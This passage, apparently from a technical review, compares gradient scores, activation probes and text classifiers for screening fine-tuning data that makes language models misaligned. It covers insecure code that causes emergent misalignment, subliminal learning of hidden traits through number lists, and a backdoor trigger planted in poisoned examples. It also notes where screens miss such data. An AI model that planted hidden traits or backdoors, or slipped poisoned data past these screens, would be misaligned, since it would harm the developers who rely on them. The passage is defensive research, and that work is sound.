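| Random noise, for comparison | 0.436 | 0.354 |

In Qwen, stable rank hardly distinguishes instructions from Wikipedia or code. In SmolLM2 the differences are small but real, since repeating a run with a new random seed changed stable rank by at most 0.0003. Scrambled text stands out in both models, so stable rank carries some information about the data. But the most concentrated change came from text with almost nothing to learn from, and Altaf has no explanation for this.

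The directions of the changes depended more clearly on the data. Altaf compared the 16 strongest directions from pairs of runs. A score of 1 means the directions are identical, and random directions score 0.02 to 0.04. In SmolLM2, two runs on the same kind of data scored 0.34 to 0.51, and two runs on different kinds scored 0.12 to 0.13. The difference was smaller in Qwen, with scores of 0.26 to 0.32 for the same kind of data and 0.20 to 0.22 for different kinds.

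Another experiment shows that the singular values of a weight change determine little about its effect. Altaf took the weight change that turns the base version of Qwen3-0.6B into the released chat model and replaced its directions with random ones, keeping every singular value the same. Adding this altered change to the base model cut its accuracy on school maths problems from 59.5% to 5.8%. With the original change, the model scores 64.5%, though with a different prompt format.

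A measure can mislead even when it uses the right directions, if it ignores their sign. Altaf trained Qwen on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then repeated the training with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the first model preferred the better answer 65% of the time, and the second was at chance. Their stable ranks were nearly the same (0.053 and 0.055). Their strongest directions overlapped by 0.27, about as much as those of two runs with correct labels (0.28).

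Cosine similarity, which does take sign into account, was 0.084 between the two runs with correct labels. The run with swapped labels had a similarity of 0.040 with one of them and 0.001 with the other. The runs shared some training pairs, so the exact sizes of these differences are hard to interpret.

Altaf recommends comparing every rank measure with its value for random noise. The choice of measure matters. The Qwen instruction update has 97% of full rank when counting singular values above 1% of the largest, close to the 99.6% for noise, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. For a single example's gradient, a fair baseline would be a random gradient made from the same number of tokens. Comparing GradSentry's scores with this baseline would be another way to check for a length effect.

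Some evidence suggests that the shape of the weight changes can reveal more. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, made 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B. Preference training rewarded harmful answers for some adapters and unhelpful answers for others. A classifier that used the size, shape and direction of the weight changes separated these two kinds perfectly, but the test set had only five adapters.

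The evidence for shape alone comes from a pilot with six adapters, where shape measures also separated the two kinds perfectly. A random score would do that one time in 15. Paul contradicts this result elsewhere in the paper, saying the pilot showed that size and shape are not enough without direction.

Paul's classifier for telling healthy adapters from harmful ones may have detected the training method instead, because all the healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning and the harmful ones from preference training. When Paul tested it on adapters built without training, it rated every one healthier than every adapter from harmful preference training. The untrained adapters make essentially a rank-one change to each matrix, and the ones Paul ran damaged the model so badly that it could no longer produce coherent text.

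### Low rank makes exact recovery easier

An entropy score has little to work with when a gradient has few directions, but the attacks that reconstruct training text benefit. The span test in *DAGER* asks whether a candidate hidden state is a combination of the hidden states in the gradient. If these span $T$ dimensions out of $D$, a random vector of length 1 has on average $T/D$ of its squared length inside the span. Its typical distance from the span is therefore about

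$$\sqrt{1-\frac{T}{D}}$$

With 6 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, a wrong candidate's distance is 0.999, close to the maximum, so the test easily rejects it. With 4,000 tokens, the distance is only 0.15, and small errors in the gradient can make wrong candidates hard to distinguish from right ones. The hidden states of a six-token answer are therefore especially easy to identify, even though the answer has too few directions to exceed GradSentry's cutoff of 0.7.

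This helps only when the gradient has low rank because the example is short, not because compression has removed directions. In the case with parts of size 10 and 3, rank-one storage keeps the hidden state $v_1$ and drops $v_2$. The span test would then reject $v_2$, the harmful token's hidden state, even though the token was in the example.

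## Whether the warning appears before training

A gradient depends on both the example and the model. As training improves the model's predictions of a piece of text, its errors on that text shrink, and the gradient changes as a result.

An example's influence can change sign during training. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to list the features of animals and plants. The example "dog" helped the network with "sparrow" while it was learning to tell animals from plants, but hurt its performance on "sparrow" later, when it was learning to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog example confirmed the pattern.

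Before training, a screener has only the original model's gradients, which may not yet show the harm.

### Insecure code, before and after

Reddy and colleagues tested this with the data that first revealed emergent misalignment, which consists of 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and 6,000 closely matched requests answered with secure code. They took two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on the insecure half, one based on Mistral-Small-24B and one on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. They asked each model open-ended questions unrelated to code and used Claude 5 Opus to pick out the clearly misaligned answers, which became the target set. They scored each code example by the average similarity between its gradient and the gradients of all the targets. They then computed the same scores in the original models, which had not been trained on the insecure code.

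| Model computing the gradients | AUC after training on insecure code | AUC in the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.604 | 0.552 |

In the original Mistral, insecure examples tended to score lower than secure ones, so a filter based on these scores would probably have removed more secure code than insecure code. With 6,000 examples on each side, chance would move the AUC by only about 0.005, so the AUCs for both original models differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. But they differ in opposite directions, and a screener could not have known which direction to expect.

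In this test, the method explained the harm after training but did not predict it. The original models even had an advantage that a real screener would lack, because the target answers came from the misaligned models, which do not exist before training.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the relationship doesn't emerge until a model has become misaligned. That conclusion fits the results for Mistral better than those for Qwen, where the bad training raised the AUC by only 0.05. Model size affected the AUC about as much. Among original Qwen2.5-Coder models, the AUC rose from 0.507 with half a billion weights to 0.549 with 3 billion, 0.573 with 7 billion and 0.590 with 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 with 32 billion.

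Mistral's high score after training could also have arisen because the misaligned model had trained on the insecure examples and not on the secure ones. Training on an example changes its gradient whether or not the example is harmful. The paper does not report two controls that would help separate these explanations: scoring insecure code that the model had not trained on, and repeating the test in a model trained on the secure half.

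The original Qwen's gradients do distinguish some kinds of insecure code. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) compared the insecure examples with a second set that had the same answers, but in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Training on the second set doesn't cause broad misalignment. In the last attention layer, gradients from the same set tended to point the same way, while gradients from different sets were often perpendicular or opposed. Giordani interprets this as two opposing learning signals.

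However, the comparison first subtracted the average gradient, which can make similar gradients look opposed. For example, the gradients $(10, 1)$ and $(10, -1)$ point almost the same way, but subtracting their average leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which are opposites. The result is good evidence that the original model's gradients separate the two sets, but not that either set's gradients point toward harm. A screener who found the two groups by clustering would still have to work out which one was harmful.

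Other methods do find some warning before training. Nadaf found that the first step of training on insecure code already pushes a model toward broad misalignment, which suggests that a better-chosen target direction might work in the original model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that the original model's activations on test questions can help predict how well aligned its answers to them will be after narrow fine-tuning, although this flags questions rather than training examples. *Alignment Forecasting* had a language model read and rate the dataset, then combined the ratings with a few other signals, such as how often each kind of failure had appeared in earlier runs. Its forecasts of which failures would follow training reached an AUC of 0.801, while language models asked directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

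### Why the Tulu 3 filter worked anyway

The SafeTulu result seems to contradict the insecure-code test. Its gradients came from Qwen 3 0.6B without any prior fine-tuning on Tulu 3, yet the filter still made other models harder to attack. On the insecure code, the original Qwen model closest to that size did no better than chance.

Reddy and colleagues suggest that the link between insecure code and behavior such as praising dictators is less direct than the one behind ordinary safety degradation, and so depends more on the model and its state. This is plausible because a safety-trained model can already comply with or refuse a harmful request, and an example that rewards compliance may make it more likely to comply from the first training step. The connection between careless code and a generally malicious character may take longer to form.

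The insecure-code test is also harder because its secure and insecure halves look so similar. Tulu 3 mixes code, chat, tables and mathematics, and some of these formats may weaken refusals more than others. A score that tracks format could therefore help on Tulu 3 but fail to distinguish secure code from insecure code.

The two experiments also measured success differently. An AUC depends on ranking individual examples correctly, whereas SafeTulu only had to be safer on average after 188,000 examples were removed, which even a weak score could achieve. The AUC of the Tulu 3 scores is unknown because nobody knows which of its examples are harmful. It would be informative to score the insecure code in the original models against the SafeRLHF answers used for Tulu 3. If the AUC stayed near 0.5, the choice of target set would not explain the difference.

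### Harmful answers from another model

Reddy and colleagues also ran a transfer test, in which they computed gradients with the same model but used the other misaligned model's harmful answers as targets. The test bears indirectly on whether a reference model that takes less compute can substitute for the model that will train on the data.

The AUC fell only slightly, from 0.865 to 0.832, when the misaligned Mistral computed the gradients with Qwen's answers as targets. It fell from 0.604 to 0.247 when the misaligned Qwen computed them with Mistral's answers. For the original models, the AUC was close to chance with swapped answers too (0.502 for Mistral and 0.535 for Qwen).

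An AUC of 0.247 is worse than chance, since secure code outscored insecure code in about three out of four pairs. Removing the top-scoring examples would probably have left a more dangerous dataset. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. Perhaps the style of Mistral's answers happens to resemble secure code in Qwen's gradients.

Screeners often use harmful answers that their reference model didn't write, as in SafeRLHF, so they could run into the same problem. A check on 20 known bad examples and 20 known good ones would catch a reversal this large, since an AUC of 0.247 would be nearly three standard errors below chance. Screeners need to repeat the check for each combination of reference model and target set, because one of the two swaps worked well.

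SafeTulu is better evidence for using low-compute reference models because its benefit carried over to other model families, but it covers only general resistance to attacks. For emergent misalignment, the transfer test gives no reason to expect a warning from a small original model.

### Data with nothing visible in it

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, is an even harder case. They told a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every response that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B among the models in which researchers have observed the effect.

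The hidden trait can be dangerous. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on number lists from a malicious teacher model, and its share of misaligned answers rose from zero to about 30%. A text filter would find nothing harmful in these lists. Gradients ought to do better, because the standard explanation of the effect is based on them.

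Suppose teacher and student start from the same weights, and acquiring the trait has moved the teacher's weights by a small amount $d$. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how much each output changes with each weight on some input. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $Jd$. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is $\eta J^\top J d$, and the overlap of this step with the teacher's own movement is

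$$d\cdot\big(\eta\,J^\top J\,d\big)=\eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student moves toward the teacher or, at worst, gets neither closer nor farther away. This is true for any input, whether it's a question about owls or a list of numbers.

The shared starting point matters. A student that starts from different weights has a different matrix $J'$, and the overlap, $\eta\,(J'd)\cdot(Jd)$, can be negative. Liu and colleagues found much weaker transfer between model families. A Gemma student gave misaligned answers 8.2% of the time after training on numbers from a malicious Gemma teacher, but only 0.2% of the time after training on numbers from a malicious Qwen teacher. A reference model from the wrong family would therefore probably miss the problem, even if the method otherwise worked well.

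The argument covers only one small step near the shared starting point, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, and does not guarantee that later steps keep moving toward the teacher. It also assumes that the teacher's weights changed, whereas in many experiments the teacher only has an extra instruction in its prompt.

The overlap can also be very small. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) trained a small teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. They trained a student, starting from the same initial weights, to match three of the teacher's outputs that were unrelated to digits, using only images of random noise. The student recognised 55% of digits, compared with 10% by chance. The cosine similarity between its training gradient and the gradient for recognising digits averaged 0.0075 and was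 positive on 78% of the steps. When they removed the overlapping part of the gradient from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student still learned the three outputs as well as before.

This suggests a basic difficulty for screening. A similarity of 0.0075 can change a model if it persists over hundreds of steps, but ordinary variation would easily hide it in a ranking of single examples.

### Looking for the hidden trait with gradients

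Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, looked for hidden animal preferences in the original model, before any training on the numbers. They averaged the error vectors over each dataset and compared the averages with known directions for 55 animals. They had given some teachers a preference by steering, which means adding an animal's direction to the model's hidden states. For these teachers, the average error vector correlated with the right animal's direction, clearly in Gemma 2B and less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they projected the average onto the vocabulary, the top tokens included no animal words.

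When teachers were prompted with an instruction, the gradients showed no sign of the preference in either model, although the students did pick it up. Hadley and Gultepe also acknowledge that they probably wouldn't have found the signal from steered teachers without knowing the animal directions in advance. They averaged over whole datasets, so that result doesn't show that the method can identify a single row.

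Liu and colleagues came closer to testing single rows. For each list of numbers, they measured the "preference gap", which is how much more likely the student was to produce the list when given the teacher's instruction than when given a neutral one. They used gradients to predict how far one training step on that row would move the student toward the trait, then took that step to check the prediction.

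The gradient predictions agreed closely with the real steps, but both correlated only weakly with the preference gap. Over 1,000 rows in the original student, these correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.27 across two models and two traits. They rose and fell during training with no steady trend. Liu and colleagues also sorted the rows into ten groups by preference gap and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's movement was much higher, at 0.77 to 0.85.

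Part of that increase comes from averaging, which removes the variation between rows, so longer training can't explain all of it. Either way, the first step on a single row is a poor guide to what a long run on many similar rows will do, even when the gradient predicts that step accurately. The measurements also require knowing the trait, and someone screening for a hidden trait doesn't know what it is.

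### Scoring after a trial run

If the signal appears only after fine-tuning has changed the model, a screener could fine-tune a copy on a sample of the data, use the copy to score every example, and then train the original on the examples that pass. Researchers already select useful data this way. *LESS* (2024) first trains on a random 5% of the data and computes its scores at several points in that run. Computing the scores with the original Llama-2 models instead made the selection clearly worse, and the paper suggests that gradients change a lot at the start of instruction tuning. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (2026) still uses such a warm-up run.

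Computing scores from the fine-tuned model doesn't always improve them. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), scores from the original GPT-2 predicted the effects of training data slightly better than scores from the fine-tuned model.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure as a screen for harmful data. The misaligned models in the insecure-code test are the nearest thing, but they had trained on the full set of bad examples and nothing else. A trial on a small sample of mixed data would face three problems:

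- The sample may contain too little poison. If 250 of a million examples carry a backdoor, a 5% sample contains about 12 of them, while Souly and colleagues needed at least 50 to plant one reliably in GPT-3.5 Turbo at their usual settings.
- The trial may end too early. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models master the narrow task before they become broadly misaligned, and that only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently.
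- The screener still needs targets. If the trial model gives harmful answers, an ordinary safety test has already raised the alarm, and the gradients serve only to find the examples responsible. If it gives none, the screener has to go back to a general target set.

The second use is still valuable, since a developer who knows a dataset is bad would rather remove the bad part than discard everything. A direct test would be to mix the insecure code into ordinary data, train on samples of different sizes, and measure the AUC on insecure examples outside each sample.

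Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea for hidden traits in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*. They fine-tuned separate copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher and looked for a weight change that all the copies shared. Suppose three datasets move the model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along the direction of some useful skill. The averages are 1 and 6, so the skill dominates. Dividing each average by the variance of its three values (0.02 and 10.7) gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the trait now ranks far higher.

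With this method, Egan and colleagues recovered animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B without specifying which trait to look for. Strengthening the direction made the model bring up the animal in unrelated conversations, and removing it suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance. However, the method needs several varied datasets from the same suspect teacher, and it identifies a trait but not the rows that carry it.

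In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) found a warning without changing the model's weights. They put 128 adjustable vectors where the system prompt normally goes and used gradients to tune them until the suspect numbers became more probable. Then they asked the model to put its "system prompt" into words and kept the sentences that best fitted the data. In 18 of 20 runs on Qwen2.5-7B, the result named the right animal. The method also worked on datasets from which the ordinary student learned no preference.

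The original model can therefore reveal the trait, but only from thousands of rows together. On average, the teacher's real instruction lowered the loss per token from 0.516 to 0.410, and the recovered instructions lowered it to 0.437. Hu and colleagues caution that the recovered wording can include invented details and may capture only a dataset's strongest effect. They tested only datasets built to have a hidden effect.

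A screener could also use a recovered instruction to find the rows, by measuring how much it raises the probability of each response, as in the preference gap, and removing the rows where the increase is largest. In Qwen, students trained on the rows with the largest gaps picked up the owl preference much more strongly than students trained on the rest. That experiment used the teacher's real instruction, and nobody has reported trying it with a recovered one. The scoring would need only forward passes, with no per-example gradients.

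## Gradients compared with text classifiers and activation probes

Text classifiers, activation probes and gradient screens all score each training example, but they use different information. A classifier such as WildGuard, a language model trained to label unsafe text, uses only the text, so its score doesn't depend on which model will be trained on that text. A probe measures how far the model's hidden states point in a direction that represents a trait such as malice. A gradient combines hidden states with error vectors, so it also reflects how well the model already predicts the text.

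Suppose a model already writes crude jokes on request, and the dataset contains a crude joke. A text classifier or a probe for crudeness may flag it. But if the model gives every token of the joke a probability near 1, the gradient is close to zero, and training on the joke would change the model very little.

The extra information in a gradient requires a backward pass, so a gradient takes about three times as much compute as a probe on the same model. The fairest test of whether the information justifies the extra compute is to use each score to remove the same number of examples from the same data, retrain, and compare the models.

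### How a gradient score reduces to a probe

Influence scores depend on the test answer, and a single answer contains a lot of incidental material. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) describe an answer in which a fine-tuned model recommends a black-market weapon for revenge and also mentions identity checks and free-speech laws. Ordinary influence scores connected this answer with training text about legal terms, tax relief and food.

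Concept Influence replaces the loss on the test answer with the strength of a concept inside the model. If $a(x)$ is the hidden state at one layer for input $x$, and $v$ is the direction of a concept such as "evil", the strength is $v\cdot a(x)$. The score of a training example $z$ is

$$-\big(\nabla_\theta\,[v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})]\big)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z)$$

It is positive if training on $z$ would strengthen the concept on the test question. (Kowal and colleagues drop the minus sign in some of their formulas.)

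Let $J$ be the matrix that records how each entry of the hidden state changes with each weight, and $\delta$ the training example's error vector at that layer. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\,[v\cdot a(x_{\text{test}})] = J_{\text{test}}^\top v \qquad\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\ell(z) = J_z^\top\,\delta$$

Leaving out the curvature matrix $H$ then turns the score into

$$-\,v^\top J_{\text{test}}\,J_z^\top\,\delta$$

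Next, Kowal and colleagues replace $J_{\text{test}}J_z^\top$ with the identity matrix, which leaves $-v\cdot\delta$. For a single token and the weight matrix that writes directly into the layer, the true product is the identity matrix multiplied by $x_{\text{test}}\cdot x_z$, the dot product of the two hidden states entering that matrix. The simplified score therefore does not account for whether the training example resembles the test question.

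Computing $\delta$ still takes a backward pass. To avoid it, they replace $-\delta$, the direction in which training would push the hidden state, with the difference between two hidden states. One is for the training answer $y$ and the other for the answer $y'$ that the model would give by itself:

$$\text{projection difference} = v\cdot\big(a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big)$$

The model now has to write an answer to every prompt. The vector filter avoids this step by using only $v\cdot a(x,y)$. Kowal and colleagues call these probes first-order approximations of Concept Influence. However, replacing the error vector with the difference between two answers is more an intuition than a derivation, since the error vector need not point along that difference.

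Leaving the model's own answer out of the score can change the ranking. Let $v=(1,0)$. Suppose the hidden state is $(3,1)$ for one example and $(2.9,1)$ for the model's own answer, while for a second example the two states are $(1,2)$ and $(-1,2)$. The vector filter scores the examples 3 and 1, but their projection differences are 0.1 and 2. The first example expresses the concept more strongly than the second, but the model's own answer already expresses it almost as strongly.

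Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and maths with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had a language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the retrained model was. For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The probes came close on opinions and medical advice, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the maths data. For sycophancy, the projection difference worked best on opinions and medical advice. In Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary influence scores did worse than the methods that use a concept direction.

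So choosing a good direction may matter as much as computing gradients. The gradient methods also had an advantage in these tests, because their test answers came from a model already trained on the bad data, while the probes needed only the original model.

On real data, the simplest probe did best. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant, a set of human-written conversations of which 2–3% are toxic, raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67. It also raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% of examples that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. These evil scores are all low, so the experiment provides little evidence about severe harm.

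### Openly harmful text

DATE-LM, the benchmark by Jiao and colleagues, covers three tasks: selecting useful training data, finding unsafe examples and tracing a model's factual claims to their source. For the unsafe examples, it uses a setup much like that of Pan and colleagues. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over three sources of unsafe text:

| Score | Harmless chats only | With refusals added |
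|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Hidden states, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Gradients (LESS), Llama 3.2 1B | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| Hidden states, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| Gradients (LESS), Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.37 |

The hidden-state score is the similarity between an example's last hidden state and those of known unsafe examples. It beat LESS in both models, but it also lost much of its accuracy when the data included refusals.

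Results varied widely with the source of the text. On JailbreakBench, whose unsafe examples have a regular structure, gradients from the 1B Llama separated them perfectly, while WildGuard scored 0.989. On ToxicChat, which comes from real users, LESS scored 0.29 and WildGuard 0.56.

Jiao and colleagues then removed the 30 highest-scoring examples and retrained. Each dataset contained between 66 and 97 unsafe examples, so even a perfect filter would have left more than half of them. These are the attack success rates, averaged over the three datasets:

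| Training data | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 40.7% | 46.0% | 62.2% |
| 30 removed by WildGuard | 45.1% | 44.2% | 57.3% |
| 30 removed by hidden states | 38.0% | 42.2% | 61.1% |
| 30 removed by LESS | 35.1% | 37.1% | 50.0% |
| No unsafe examples | 33.3% | 36.9% | 50.0% |

Filtering with LESS gave the lowest compliance rate in all nine combinations of model and dataset, although WildGuard was better at recognising unsafe text. LESS may have found the most damaging examples, but the results look noisy. On ToxicChat, the 8B model complied with 22.7% of requests after LESS filtering, which left two-thirds of the unsafe examples in the data, and with 32.0% after training on no unsafe examples. It's hard to see why leaving unsafe examples in the data would make the model safer.

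The reported percentages are also consistent with tests of only 10 to 30 prompts, each answered five times. The target sets are the same sizes, so the safety test may have used the same prompts that LESS used to score the data. Jiao and colleagues did not remove 30 random examples for comparison. They also did not retrain on the data with refusals, where LESS makes more mistakes.

Gradient similarity did worse than both random selection and averaged hidden states at choosing useful training data. Llama 3 8B scored 58.4% on a test of general knowledge after training on examples chosen by gradient similarity, 60.2% with random examples and 62.4% with examples chosen by averaged hidden states. Gradients did better at tracing facts. Jiao and colleagues changed some training facts, for example by replacing Microsoft with Google, and looked for the examples behind a model's wrong answers. With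 Pythia 1B, the top 50 results from gradient similarity included 49% of the relevant examples, compared with 38% for hidden states and 31% for a keyword search. With the 8B model, gradients and hidden states tied at 63%.

### Gradients of hidden states

A screener can also stop the backward pass at a hidden state instead of continuing to the weights. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao et al., 2025) does this with representation gradient tracing (RepT). At one layer, RepT concatenates the hidden state $h$ of the last prompt token and the error vector $\delta$ of the first response token. It scores a training example by the cosine similarity between the example's concatenated vector and that of a known bad answer.

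RepT and ordinary gradients use similar information but combine it differently. The inner product of two single-token weight gradients multiplies the similarity of the hidden states, $h\cdot h'$, by the similarity of the errors, $\delta\cdot\delta'$, whereas RepT adds them, which gives $h\cdot h' + \delta\cdot\delta'$ before scaling.

Two examples with similar prompts can therefore match in RepT even if their errors have nothing in common.

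In one test, 250 of 5,000 examples were openly harmful. In another, 5% of the prompts began with the trigger "TY" and the responses contained an insult. This is the share of bad examples among the 100 highest-ranked, in Llama-2-7B:

| | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---|---|
| RepT | 99.6% | 99.9% |
| LESS | 42.5% | 8.5% |
| Random order | 5% | 5% |

The test was easier than real screening. RepT computed its scores in a model that had already learned the bad behaviour, and it started from examples of bad answers. In the backdoor test, the prompts for those answers contained the trigger, and a screener who knows the trigger can simply search for it. The harmful requests also looked very different from the clean data, which came from Alpaca with no added refusals. The hidden-state score in DATE-LM was nearly perfect under such conditions too, but fell to 0.59 when refusals were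 added. The error vector might help RepT handle added refusals, since "Sure" and "I'm sorry" produce different errors, but the paper doesn't test this. It also doesn't test a text classifier or retrain the model after removing examples.

### When every example is bad

A classifier can recognise bad advice almost perfectly without showing which pieces of advice do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They removed 20% of the examples by different scores and retrained 12 times for each:

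| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

This is probably the best evidence that gradients add information beyond a text score. The result also held for bad advice on cars and education, and plain cosine similarity did nearly as well as scores that use curvature. However, Paulo and colleagues computed the influence scores in the misaligned model, using its own answers as targets. WildGuard used neither the model nor its answers, and its developers did not design it to rank examples that are all unsafe.

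When half the advice was good, WildGuard separated good advice from bad with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for influence scores. Paulo and colleagues say the two filters changed the misalignment rate about equally in this case, but they also say influence scores filtered better. Either way, WildGuard's almost perfect detection gave it no clear advantage after retraining.

Retraining can be an insensitive test of a detector when much of the bad data stays in. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) mixed bad medical advice with an equal amount of ordinary chat and trained Qwen2.5-14B on it. The trained model gave misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Deleting a random quarter of the bad examples lowered this to 26.8%, a difference that could be chance, and deleting half lowered it to 26.3%. Epifano knew which examples were bad, so every deletion was correct. A filter with perfect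 precision could therefore look useless if it removed only a quarter or half of the bad examples.

Replacing the same examples with correct answers worked much better, with a rate of 19.5% when a quarter were replaced and 14.1% when half were. When a language-model judge chose the most harmful quarter to rewrite, the rate fell by another 3.5 points. A text score can help even when the examples are uniformly bad, if the developer corrects them instead of deleting them.

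### Examples that look harmless

LARF, the layer-aware filter by Li and colleagues, looks for safety-degrading examples in the model's hidden states. To find the best layer, it makes each layer's weights 10% or 20% larger or smaller and counts how often the model refuses a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Llama 3, the 13th layer had the greatest effect. LARF then compares each example's last hidden state $r$ at that layer with the average for harmful answers and the average for refusals:

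$$\text{score} = \cos(r,\,\bar r_{\text{harm}})-\cos(r,\,\bar r_{\text{safe}})$$

LARF has the same form as He and colleagues' gradient score. Fine-tuning Llama 3 on the 1,000 highest-scoring rows of Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 35.5% when the rows were ranked by LARF and 35.0% when they were ranked by gradients. On the closely related Llama 3.1, the rates were 39.0% for LARF and 12.5% for gradients, compared with 18.5% for random rows.

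Li and colleagues also tested removal, which is closer to what a screener does. They took 10,000 examples each of code, medical questions and maths, removed 2,000 by each score, and retrained. The attack success rates, averaged over Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, were:

| Training data | Random removal | LARF | Harmful minus refusal gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 26.7% | 21.3% | 23.1% |
| Medical questions | 22.0% | 19.8% | 25.3% |
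| Maths | 19.8% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

Across all three, LARF lowered the rate by 2.7 points compared with random removal, while the gradient method made no difference. But LARF scores the whole response and the gradient method scores only the first ten tokens, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the backward pass.

A simple text rule might also do well on Alpaca. With Llama 3.1, 872 of the 1,000 rows LARF ranked highest were written point by point, compared with 276 in an average thousand, and they were two and a half times as long as usual. Li and colleagues did not try removing long lists or include a text judge. Reddy and colleagues' gradient filter beat a judge on Tulu 3, but the judge's coarse ratings make that result hard to interpret.

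### Tracing a behaviour after training

After preference training, OLMo 2 7B began complying with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. Goodfire's researchers already knew about this problem and used it to compare all three signals. To build the probe, they collected 150 such prompts and averaged the difference in hidden states between the new, compliant answers and the earlier refusals. They then ranked the 378,000 preference pairs by how closely the difference between the accepted and rejected responses matched the probe.

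For comparison, they adapted LESS to preference training, with the same 150 prompts as targets, and had GPT-5-mini rate how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. They removed up to 30,000 pairs by each ranking and retrained. With 30,000 pairs removed, the probe's ranking reduced the harmful behaviour most, by 63%. With 3,000 removed, the smallest number tested, the GPT-5-mini and LESS rankings reduced it more than the probe's did.

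Swapping the accepted and rejected labels on the 30,000 pairs the probe ranked highest worked better than removing those pairs. It reduced the behaviour by 78% but slightly lowered maths performance. The preference data came from 20 language models, and dropping every pair that involved the four worst models reduced the behaviour by 84%, though which four were worst depended on the ranking method.

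Only the judge could have screened this data beforehand, since the probe and LESS both need the finished model.

### What each signal costs

Most of these studies report how long scoring took, and gradients were always slower than hidden states:

| Study and data | Hidden states | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues, 200,000 examples | 4 hours on one L40S | 9 hours on one L40S |
| Goodfire, 378,000 pairs | 12 H100-hours (about $30) | 128 H100-hours (about $320) |
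| Kowal and colleagues, 1,000 examples | 57 seconds, or 142 with the model's own answers | 1,170 seconds |
| Li and colleagues, all of Alpaca | half an hour on one A100 | 3 hours on four A100s |

Gradient methods take about 2 to 24 times as long as the methods they are compared with, but a backward pass alone should account for a factor of only about 3. Much of the rest comes from choices such as adding curvature or computing gradients at several checkpoints. Kowal and colleagues' times don't include preparing the curvature matrix. Gradients can take much less compute with a very small model, which SimpleLoRIF used to process nearly a million examples in about eight H100-hours.

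RepT's speed advantage over LESS depends on which weights the developer trains. With LoRA on Llama-2-7B, RepT took 0.37 hours and LESS took 0.56 hours. With full fine-tuning, RepT took 0.43 hours and LESS took 140 hours, because LESS then had to compress gradients for all seven billion weights.

The probe's reported cost leaves out the search for the 150 prompts, so Goodfire's judge, at $500, may not be the most expensive option. The researchers started with 8,000 prompts and had two models each generate 100 answers per prompt with the formatting instruction and 100 without it. GPT-5-mini then scored all 3.2 million answers. At the judge's average price per response, the scoring alone would cost about $2,100, although many of these answers were short refusals. LESS used the same 150 prompts, so its reported cost leaves out the search too.

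A text classifier has to score each dataset only once, whichever models will train on it, but probes and gradients need a new pass over the data for each model if the scores are to reflect that model.

### Which signal suits which data

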